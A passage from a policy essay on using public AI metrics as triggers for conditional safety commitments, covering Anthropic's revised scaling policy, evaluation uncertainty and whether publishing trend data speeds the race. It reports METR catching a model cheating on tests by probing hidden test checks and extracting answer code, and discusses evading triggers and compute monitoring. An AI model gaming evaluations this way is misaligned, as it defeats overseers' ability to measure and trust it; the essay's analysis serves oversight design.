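With p set at 15, the left side is 6 and the right side is 7.5, so the agency would withhold the figure. A total for all AI chips would be much safer to publish. The five largest owners hold 71%, leaving 29% for everyone else, far more than 15% of any one company's share. Totals for training the largest models would often fail the test, and the agency would withhold them unless the companies agreed to publication.

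An official yearly total for chips would show how far off Epoch's quarterly estimates were, and Epoch could then correct its method for the months between official totals. Companies cannot report capability in the same way, because the result depends on who sets the test and how hard they try to get the model's best performance. METR and the UK institute would still have to measure it, with whatever access the companies allowed.

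## Public indicators as triggers for commitments

Companies or governments could promise in advance to act once a published figure reaches a stated value. For example, they could promise to admit outside inspectors when the best models can handle a month's work. The figure is an indicator, a measured quantity that people take as a sign of something harder to observe. The stated value is a trigger, and the promise is a conditional commitment. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can make the same promise, because those who expect no danger expect to give up little by making it.

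A usable trigger has to meet five requirements:

1. Outsiders can check the indicator.
2. The parties it binds cannot easily manipulate it.
3. It reaches the stated value early enough for the promised action to help.
4. The parties settle the method in advance, including what to do about errors and missing data.
5. They name someone to declare that the indicator has reached the value.

### The Sahm rule's false alarm

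In the United States, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body, decides when a recession began. It weighs several indicators without a set formula, and sometimes announces a recession only after it has ended. The economist Claudia Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, wanted help to reach households much sooner. She proposed that the government automatically pay everyone a lump sum, worth 0.7% of GDP in total, once the unemployment rate had risen by at least 0.5 percentage points. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) gives the indicator that grew out of this idea:

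reading = average unemployment rate over three months − lowest such average in the previous 12 months

A reading of 0.5 or more signals a recession. The rule does well on the list above because a public body publishes the unemployment rate every month and anyone can do the subtraction. In all nine recessions since 1960, the reading reached 0.5 by the fourth month. The rule gave one clear false alarm, in 1976, and two signals that came before the recession started.

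In July 2024 the Sahm rule reading reached 0.53. Sahm said the same day that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). The economy was still growing, and about a third of the past year's rise in unemployment came from people entering or returning to the workforce, not from lost jobs. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025) listed the reading among several recession signals that no recession had followed.

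If Congress had enacted Sahm's payments, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion to fight a recession that did not happen. The old relationship between rising unemployment and recession had not held, even though nobody had manipulated the figures.

Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* argues against relying on a single threshold, since the reading was above 0.5 only because the official rates are rounded. It cites the economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, who convert a similar indicator into a probability of recession that rises from zero at 0.3 points to 100% at 0.8. On that scale, a reading of 0.5 means a 40% chance of recession.

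Sahm had also suggested a less automatic version. Congress would decide in advance the size of the payments and how to deliver them. When the indicator reached its trigger, members would vote on whether to release the money. In 2024, that vote would have given them a chance to hear why the signal was probably wrong.

### Pandemic bonds that paid late

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up a fund to help the poorest countries during outbreaks. Part of it was insurance, which the Bank bought in 2017 by selling bonds to investors and making similar contracts with insurers. Investors earned interest but lost their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

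- at least 250 cases in the running total;
- at least 250 deaths in countries that can borrow from the Bank;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in cases in the Bank's borrowing countries.

The Bank had chosen these conditions with the World Health Organization (WHO), and a private firm, AIR Worldwide, used WHO data to calculate whether an outbreak met them.

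| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Start of the outbreak |
| 24 March 2020 | End of the 12-week wait |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 17 April | AIR reports that the outbreak meets every condition |
| 27 April | The fund divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | All the money has reached them |

The growth test needed two consecutive weeks of data and then a report, so AIR could not announce the result until more than two weeks after 31 March.

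The World Bank defends the timing by noting that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the conditions. That percentage implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, which was the count on 31 March. By the time AIR reported, the count had passed 2 million. Low counts in poor countries also partly reflected a shortage of tests. The defence is fair in one respect, because most of these countries got money before their worst months, but a fund meant for early response should not require 250 deaths before it pays out.

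The conditions could also exclude a disaster entirely. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *The devil's in the detail* that the bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks of 2018 and 2019. The larger outbreak killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo but only a few in Uganda, so it never met the condition of 20 deaths in a second country. A committee of donors could also release money from the fund's cash reserve at its discretion. It released $61.4 million for the Congolese outbreaks, and the money moved within days of approval.

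The bonds did show that parties with opposed interests can agree in advance to rely on a public statistic. Investors bought the bonds even though they could lose money depending on the WHO's counts. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the poorest countries received almost twice that, but the Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

### If-then commitments

The best-known conditional commitments in AI depend on what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model's release or development until they are.

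His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach someone to a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He has in mind a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such help, and must store it so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it.

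Nobody can test this tripwire directly, because the experiment would involve real weapons. Researchers can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that are about as difficult, with and without the model's help. Most testing is simpler and only asks the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well might still be no use in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become mandatory when easy tests suggest the tripwire is near.

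These commitments use almost none of the public data on AI. Time horizons and training compute are weak evidence of whether a model can give weapons advice, and publishing details of the most relevant tests could help someone build a weapon. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results. Karnofsky accepts that voluntary promises will not stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and thinks the system will eventually need outside auditors and regulation.

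### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind by mid-2024. Anthropic's was the strictest about stopping development. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

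Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise. The company argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

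- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

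Karnofsky anticipated the problem in a 2024 article and suggested that companies include an escape clause, which would let them abandon a commitment if a less careful rival was close to overtaking them. A company with such a clause would pause unless it could show that a rival was close. The new policy reverses the burden of proof, so the company continues unless it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or that all of them are safe. Such evidence will rarely exist in a close race.

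The collective-action argument has merit, because a pause by one company does little if the others continue. But any company could make the same argument at any time, and this company has weakened a promise that was valuable mainly because it would be inconvenient to keep.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Public trend data could help it judge who is ahead. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's capability index. The top score had risen by 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, so at that rate the lead was about seven weeks. A company could define a "significant lead" as, say, six months on a named index, and outsiders could check whether the promise applied.

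The definition of "highly capable" is harder to check. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic's progress had sped up almost twofold. If METR's baseline is similar to the policy's, that estimate almost reaches the trigger, and the plausible range includes values on both sides of it. Under the February text, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

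The rules keep changing. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and operate independently would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards at the levels the company had first considered. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic's version list shows three more revisions between February and the end of May 2026. Some of these changes reflect learning, and a company that could never correct a badly chosen trigger would probably choose very weak ones. But when a company revises its own rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding a commitment.

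*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the complaint further. It lists conditions that people might have set in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims, and argues that AI has now met or nearly met all of them. On this view, companies should already have paused. The argument depends on guessing what people would have written, but it shows why a commitment needs an exact condition and someone to declare when it has been met.

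### Proposals to pace or cap development

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Resident evaluators could declare that a model has reached a trigger, a job missing from most company policies, but only if their contracts let them announce it publicly.

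Coordinating the pace is harder to write into an agreement. Suppose developers agreed to let the largest training run double each year instead of growing fivefold. Better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, so the effective growth rates would be

with the agreement: 2 × 2.5 = 5-fold a year

without it: 5 × 2.5 ≈ 13-fold a year

Progress would slow a great deal but remain fast. Rival companies might also break competition law if they agreed to this on their own, so they would probably need a government's approval. Governments would then have to decide how much of a lead to give up, and Qian found no clear answer to this in Washington.

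Some draft treaties would cap compute outright. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, published a draft that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4 and less than a third of that used for DeepSeek V3. Governments would also monitor clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, the largest unmonitored cluster would take almost six years to reach the cap. A 2023 open letter calling for an AI treaty proposed a global limit that would fall as algorithms improved. If the limit started at 10²⁴ FLOP and halved every nine months, it would fall to about 6×10²² FLOP in three years.

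This kind of cap doesn't depend on a warning sign, so late measurements of capability can't undermine it. But every country would immediately give up the benefits of larger models, whether or not those models would have been dangerous. Inspectors would also have to verify compute that developers have strong reasons to hide.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* describes an alternative that builds on if-then commitments. Countries would sign now and stop later if tests found that AI had reached agreed danger signs. Such a treaty is much easier to sign, because a government that considers the danger remote gives up almost nothing. One objection in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a LessWrong post on the same plan, is that countries would keep racing until the danger was close and then hope they could stop.

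A buffer partly answers this serious objection, and trend data can indicate how large the buffer should be. METR's time horizons for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 imply a doubling about every 4.7 months. If measuring a new model takes two weeks, an outside review one month, and a decision by governments three months, horizons would almost double in that time. A treaty meant to stop development at a 32-hour horizon would therefore need its trigger at about 16 hours. If progress speeds up, that buffer will be too small.

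### When a measurement falls on both sides of the line

A 16-hour trigger would already have been difficult to apply. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. As an illustration, treat the interval as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the true horizon follows a bell curve. The middle estimate is then

√(8.5 × 55) ≈ 21.6 hours

and the standard deviation of the logarithm is

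ln(55 / 8.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.48

Assuming a bell curve, the 16-hour line is 0.63 standard deviations below the middle, so there is about a 74% chance that the model was above it. For a 32-hour line, the chance is about 20%. METR did not publish these probabilities. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so the top of the interval mostly reflects a lack of long tasks.

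Mythos Preview therefore reached the trigger if the commitment uses the middle estimate, but not if it requires the whole interval to be above 16 hours. With an interval of the same relative width, a model would meet the stricter requirement only once its middle estimate reached about 41 hours. At the recent pace of progress, that would happen about six months after the middle estimate reached 16 hours.

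The right wording depends on what the commitment requires. If C is the cost of acting needlessly and B is the cost of failing to act when action was needed, acting is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

p > C / (C + B)

If an unneeded safety audit does a ninth as much harm as missing a real danger, an audit is worth doing whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, so a 20% chance is enough. If an unneeded long pause does as much harm as missing the danger, the probability has to be above 50%. A commitment could therefore begin with less burdensome steps, such as notifying a regulator or admitting evaluators, and require more burdensome ones only when the evidence is stronger. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that an agreement needs a certain penalty, and an uncertain indicator reading makes the penalty less certain.

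Cheating was another difficulty with later models, in addition to the interval. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual set-up. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. On another it extracted the hidden source code that contained the answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

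| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not meaningful |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. A commitment that specified METR's standard rule in advance would at least give a single answer. But under that rule, a model's horizon falls each time METR catches it cheating, so a developer could stay below the trigger with a less trustworthy model. A sensible commitment would make frequent cheating a separate trigger.

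### Tests that wear out, break or depend on the software

A published test can stop working before a commitment that relies on it takes effect. Time horizons are close to this point. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another LessWrong post, discusses replacements that could show whether AI is speeding up research but would not give results in human hours. With these replacements, METR might know a lot about next year's models but be unable to say whether any had passed 200 hours, so a commitment written in hours could not be checked when it mattered most.

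Corrections cause a smaller version of the same problem. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in a setting that constrains the shape of its fitted curves, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce an 18-hour horizon to 14.4 hours, so a developer that had started a costly safeguard at a 16-hour threshold could claim it had never been obliged to. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that many other reasonable modelling choices would also lower recent models' 50% horizons and often raise their 80% horizons. The parties to a commitment should decide beforehand whether a correction cancels an action that has already begun.

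FrontierMath needed a larger correction because Epoch had found errors in 42% of its problems. The corrected set has 43 problems in its hardest tier, down from 50. Not every error made a problem unsolvable. But if a quarter of a test's answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score only 75%, and a commitment triggered at 80% will never take effect. On the corrected set, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one problem and then the last one, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

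The same model can also get two very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The foundation reasonably ranks models by the standard score, but a safety trigger should use the higher one, because someone trying to cause harm would use the best software available.

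### Compute, capability and revenue compared

Developers and governments could also use revenue or profit as an indicator. California and New York already do so in a small way, through the revenue tests in their AI laws. In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share their profits if those profits exceeded a large fraction of the world's economic output.

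| Requirement | Training compute | Capability | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check | Only roughly for closed models | Yes, if they can rerun the test | Well for listed companies, poorly for private ones |
| Hard to manipulate | A developer can hide runs or use methods that do not count | A developer can train for the test or hold back a model's ability | A company can shift sales between periods, though auditors look for this |
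| Early enough | Known before training | Known only after training | Often months after a model's release |
| Settled method | Mostly, with disputes over synthetic data and merged models | Changes as tests wear out | Long-standing accounting rules |
| Someone to declare it | The Commission in the EU | Usually the developer | Auditors |

Revenue is the easiest of these indicators to verify but the least informative about danger. A company can earn billions from a harmless product, and a dangerous model may earn nothing before its release. A trigger should use audited figures, because the "annualised" revenue that a private company announces is often just one good month multiplied by 12. Revenue suits financial commitments, such as the windfall clause, and exemptions for small companies.

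Compute works best as a filter for choosing which models to test, as in existing laws. Capability should decide what happens next, because it is the indicator most closely tied to harm. A rough compute estimate would then usually lead to a test rather than a ban, so errors would do much less damage.

### Goodhart's law and how to answer it

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Nvidia's H20 chip, for example, was 32 TPP below the export limit. A developer bound by a 16-hour trigger could likewise aim for a model that measures 15 hours.

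AI developers usually want high benchmark scores because they attract customers. A developer that wants to stay below a trigger while advertising the best model has to make conflicting claims about the same system, and a public score makes those claims easy to compare. This protection does not apply to models that a company uses only internally, or to dangerous skills that no company advertises.

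One answer to Goodhart's law is to use several indicators, because manipulating all of them is harder. The rates of false alarms and missed dangers then depend on how many indicators have to agree. Suppose each of three indicators raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger and misses a real danger 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can trigger the commitment, the false alarm rate is about 27% and the miss rate is about 3%. If all three have to agree, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but the miss rate rises to about 66%.

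| Rule | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 22% |
| All three | 0.1% | 66% |

The two-of-three rule is better than a single indicator on both counts. The pandemic bonds required an outbreak to meet every condition, which put them at the slow end of the table. Real AI indicators are not independent, though, so the gains would be smaller than the table suggests. Training a model to do well on one software test probably helps it on others, and several of the best indicators come from Epoch and METR, which share funders.

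Another answer is to keep test questions secret. METR keeps its tasks private for this reason, and it tests openly released models only through services that keep no record of the data. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, so secrecy protects the second requirement while weakening the first. The usual compromise is to publish old questions as new ones replace them, which works only if someone keeps paying for new questions.

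A human panel can consider things that no formula anticipates. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this might work. METR had no usable time horizon for the model, so it judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and fell short of OpenAI's critical level for AI self-improvement. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post and could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

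Panels can also be slow, as the dating of American recessions shows, and companies can lobby them. Both weaknesses matter less if the promised action starts automatically and the panel can only stop it. For example, a developer would have to suspend the release of new models once two of three indicators reached their triggers, and the suspension would stay in force unless an independent panel published reasons to lift it within 30 days. Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within the same period, so the deadline is realistic. The panel would have to justify lifting the suspension to everyone who could see the same figures.

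## Whether publication also speeds up the race

A public chart that helps an evaluator see that a trigger is near can also help a developer see how far it is behind a rival. Some critics therefore think that publishing trend data speeds up AI development more than it helps anyone slow it down. Investors could spend more because the trend looks dependable, developers could learn what they have to match, and governments could treat the figures as a league table. The evidence and possible remedies differ for each of these effects.

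### Attracting investment

Soon after Epoch was founded, a critic on an online forum for effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the work on AI safety, warned that getting people more excited about scaling up models could be counterproductive. The critic's example was an *Economist* article that had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale".

*The Economist*'s article *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) included a chart of the training compute of selected systems since 1950, based on a paper by Sevilla and colleagues. The chart's title was enthusiastic, but the article also quoted researchers who thought the field had accepted "bigger is better" without question. The article reported that American venture capitalists had invested a record $115 billion in AI companies the year before the chart appeared, which is good evidence against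 the worry that publishing such data speeds up the race.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since had Epoch graphs in a slide deck, according to a comment on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a fundraising page for Epoch. The commenter considers this a promising sign of influence. Microsoft had its own reasons to buy chips, but people usually put graphs in a slide deck to persuade someone.

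Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* is probably more useful to an investor than any record of past training runs. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, in which Epoch examined the possible bottlenecks to further scaling and found that each could likely be overcome.

Opponents of scaling use the same database. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) uses Epoch's data to show that the resources models need are growing faster than the available compute. It attributes the investment boom to the assumption that bigger models are better. Whether a chart encourages or discourages investment depends partly on the interpretation published with it.

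A modest effect on investment would be almost impossible to detect. If published figures made training compute grow 2% faster, developers would reach in 98 weeks what would otherwise take 100, and after four years the frontier would be about a month ahead. But Epoch's estimate of the growth rate is uncertain by more than 10% either way. It would be easier to look for short-term effects, such as movements in chipmakers' share prices in the hours after Epoch publishes a sales estimate.

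### Showing rivals what to match

The strongest theoretical case against publication comes from a model published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on. In a simple version, two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The probability of avoiding disaster is the winner's safety level. Each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

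If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each sets its safety level at 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could win by dropping all precautions. The lead averages 1/3, so the risk rises to 67%.

Information can make this race safer. In one race in four the lead is greater than 1/2, and a leader that knows this is safer than one that doesn't. Information makes the race more dangerous when it is close, like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models were about seven weeks apart on Epoch's capability index in September 2026.

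The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, with a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leader has gone. Both firms stop by a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for neither to stop, and disaster is then certain.

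Faster monitoring is not always better in their model either. When a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, slightly faster monitoring reduces what it loses by waiting and stopping second. This can eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately, though fast enough monitoring restores it.

The two models are compatible because they concern different information. Knowing who is ahead makes a close race worse, while knowing that a rival has stopped makes it easier to stop. Public trend data is much better at showing who is ahead. Benchmark scores appear within days of a model's release, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has paused a training run. This is probably the most serious theoretical objection to publishing capability rankings. It is a much weaker objection to publishing data on chips and construction, which would help somewhat in detecting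 a pause.

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

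Contrary to the researchers' prediction, a higher maximum risk did not make people play more safely, with no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. In later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The first result was robust, but the second was borderline, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. Every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding them would have made people play more safely.

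The evidence is more direct for benchmarks, which give developers a target as well as a ranking. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath. A Google DeepMind researcher told Epoch AI that the company applies the method behind the capability index to its internal models, which "supports a wide variety of decision-making". He also hoped to use it to forecast dangerous capabilities, so some of the benefit may go to safety.

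### A scoreboard for governments

There is strong evidence that governments use the data to see who is ahead in AI. A report by the Council of Economic Advisers cites Epoch's 74% figure for the American share of compute. It compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and ranks the US first, China second and the EU third. Near the beginning, it quotes President Trump's declaration that America will win the AI race. Some American politicians have also proposed capping China's compute at a percentage of America's.

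South Korea's government aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. When Epoch added three models from the Korean company LG to its list of notable AI models, The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* presented this as a good sign for that goal. In April 2026, Korea's science ministry announced that Stanford's AI Index, which uses Epoch's data, had ranked the country third, according to The Korea Times (2026). Korea had five notable models, behind the US with 50 and China with 30.

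Ten days later the ministry announced that Stanford, which it had asked to check again, would raise its count of Korean models from five to eight. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that the eight include all five models from a government-backed project. One of the other three analyses pathology images and counts as much as an American frontier model. In August, Deputy Prime Minister Bae told the State Council that Korea had secured its place in the top three. Money Today (2026) reported this along with a warning against complacency and a call for better models.

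Korea's case shows that a government can set a goal in terms of a ranking, use outsiders' counts to claim success, and ask for a recount. It does not show that the ranking caused extra spending, because Korea already had the goal when the index came out. The extra models may also do little to advance the frontier.

Publishing data can also reduce the pressure to race, since a country with a large and undisputed lead can slow down at less risk. Without good figures, governments may assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and in spring 1961 President Kennedy sped up America's missile programme. That September, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

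### What Epoch held back

Epoch took the objection seriously from the start. In the early forum discussion, a staff member explained that anyone at Epoch could object to a planned publication. The staff would then weigh the harm against the benefit and consult trusted outsiders if they could not agree. Epoch shared some of the unpublished work privately.

The staff member recalled three in-depth discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. But in at least three other cases, Epoch had dropped a project or cut something from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The staff member still thought that people in AI safety had become too secretive, and that talk of scaling would hardly persuade big companies to invest more because their incentives were already huge.

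Critics on another forum, where many members expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, later judged Epoch's overall effect more harshly. One argued that Epoch was telling investors and policymakers how valuable AI would be and which bottlenecks to work around, and giving developers benchmarks to optimise for, while hardly mentioning the risks. After several staff left to found Mechanize, another wrote that the case for Epoch doing more good than harm had become much weaker. Others defended Epoch, including an employee who argued that AI safety would suffer if it relied only on forecasts by its own advocates.

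Sevilla replied to the first critic in a personal capacity. He said he took the risks seriously but had become more sceptical of them, and would currently favour slightly faster development, though he felt "very nervous" about this. He explained that Epoch's managers had chosen not to discuss risk publicly, partly because they disagreed about it and partly because doing so would alienate people who doubted it. He also accepted that FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training (training a model across separate sites) plausibly speed up AI. He wrote that Epoch was willing to make such trade-offs to give people reliable evidence.

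Epoch AI's public account of its purpose has changed somewhat. In its *2022 impact report*, Epoch said it aimed to improve governance, partly by studying which levers could influence AI progress. By 2025, it would take on projects even if they sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was public understanding.

### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that leading companies already hold better data. That is true for their own models, but it is mostly an assumption for their rivals' models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have all paid Epoch for work, which suggests that Epoch gives them something they lack. They could probably have produced it themselves a little later, so Epoch's work may save them only months.

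The reply that investors can buy private reports has better support. Analysts sell data on chip shipments, and the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater have paid for Epoch's advice. But this is a better defence of the free data than of Epoch, because a private briefing to an investor carries the risk that critics worry about, while legislators and smaller countries learn nothing from it. The fees subsidise the public data, but that justifies the briefings only if the public data does more good than harm.

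Defenders also point out that secrecy would leave the public and smaller states uninformed. There is evidence that these groups use the data, such as the German report on compute strategy, but little evidence that the data changed what a government did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. This is an argument and not a finding, but if it is right, a public record becomes more valuable as the race speeds up.

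The amount AI companies spend on compute is good evidence for the claim that the incentives are already huge. When companies already spend that much, published charts are unlikely to have a large effect on the race, though they could have a small one.

### Delay, aggregation and withholding forecasts

Publishers could reduce the harm without stopping publication, but each way of doing so makes something harder to check.

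| Measure | Harm it reduces most | What becomes harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Showing rivals what to match | Whether anyone is breaking a current agreement |
| Publish only totals | Showing rivals what to match | Any single company, site or chip |
| Publish records but no forecasts | Attracting investment | Whether a planned threshold or buffer is sensible |
| Withhold advice on overcoming bottlenecks | Attracting investment and helping developers | How a developer might evade monitoring |

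Delaying publication is harmful because AI changes quickly. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute grows 25-fold in two years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down, pause and start again. In this model, mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time, because a firm that breaks the understanding can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Delayed publication would keep that progress hidden for longer if the rival had no other way to find out.

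Publishing only totals protects individual companies but hides errors. Epoch's large overestimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was found because Epoch had published a separate figure for that chip. The same error would have been at most about 7% of a worldwide total, and nobody outside Epoch could have traced it. Totals for each country would also still show which country is ahead.

Some theoretical work supports withholding forecasts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational, because neither side is sure that anyone can win. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about where the danger starts destroyed cooperation. A publisher would find it hard to create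 doubt about whether superintelligence is possible without also creating doubt about where the danger starts.

Withholding forecasts would also achieve little, because anyone can extend a straight line on a published chart. Regulators would lose careful projections, such as estimates of how many models will exceed a compute threshold, and would have to rely on cruder ones.

It would be better to draw the line between measuring AI and explaining how to build more of it. Epoch could keep publishing estimates of chips, data centres and training runs while holding back technical work on removing obstacles to scaling. Outsiders could still check the records almost as easily. But withholding research on distributed training would make it harder for regulators to judge whether developers could avoid detection by spreading a large run over many small sites. Epoch could share that work with regulators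 privately, as it did with some unpublished work in its early years.

Withholding any data also makes the record harder to interpret, because a gap could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked or that the publisher withheld what it found. Epoch could reduce this problem by publishing a yearly count of the items it withheld, with the general reason for each, though readers would still have to trust its reasons.
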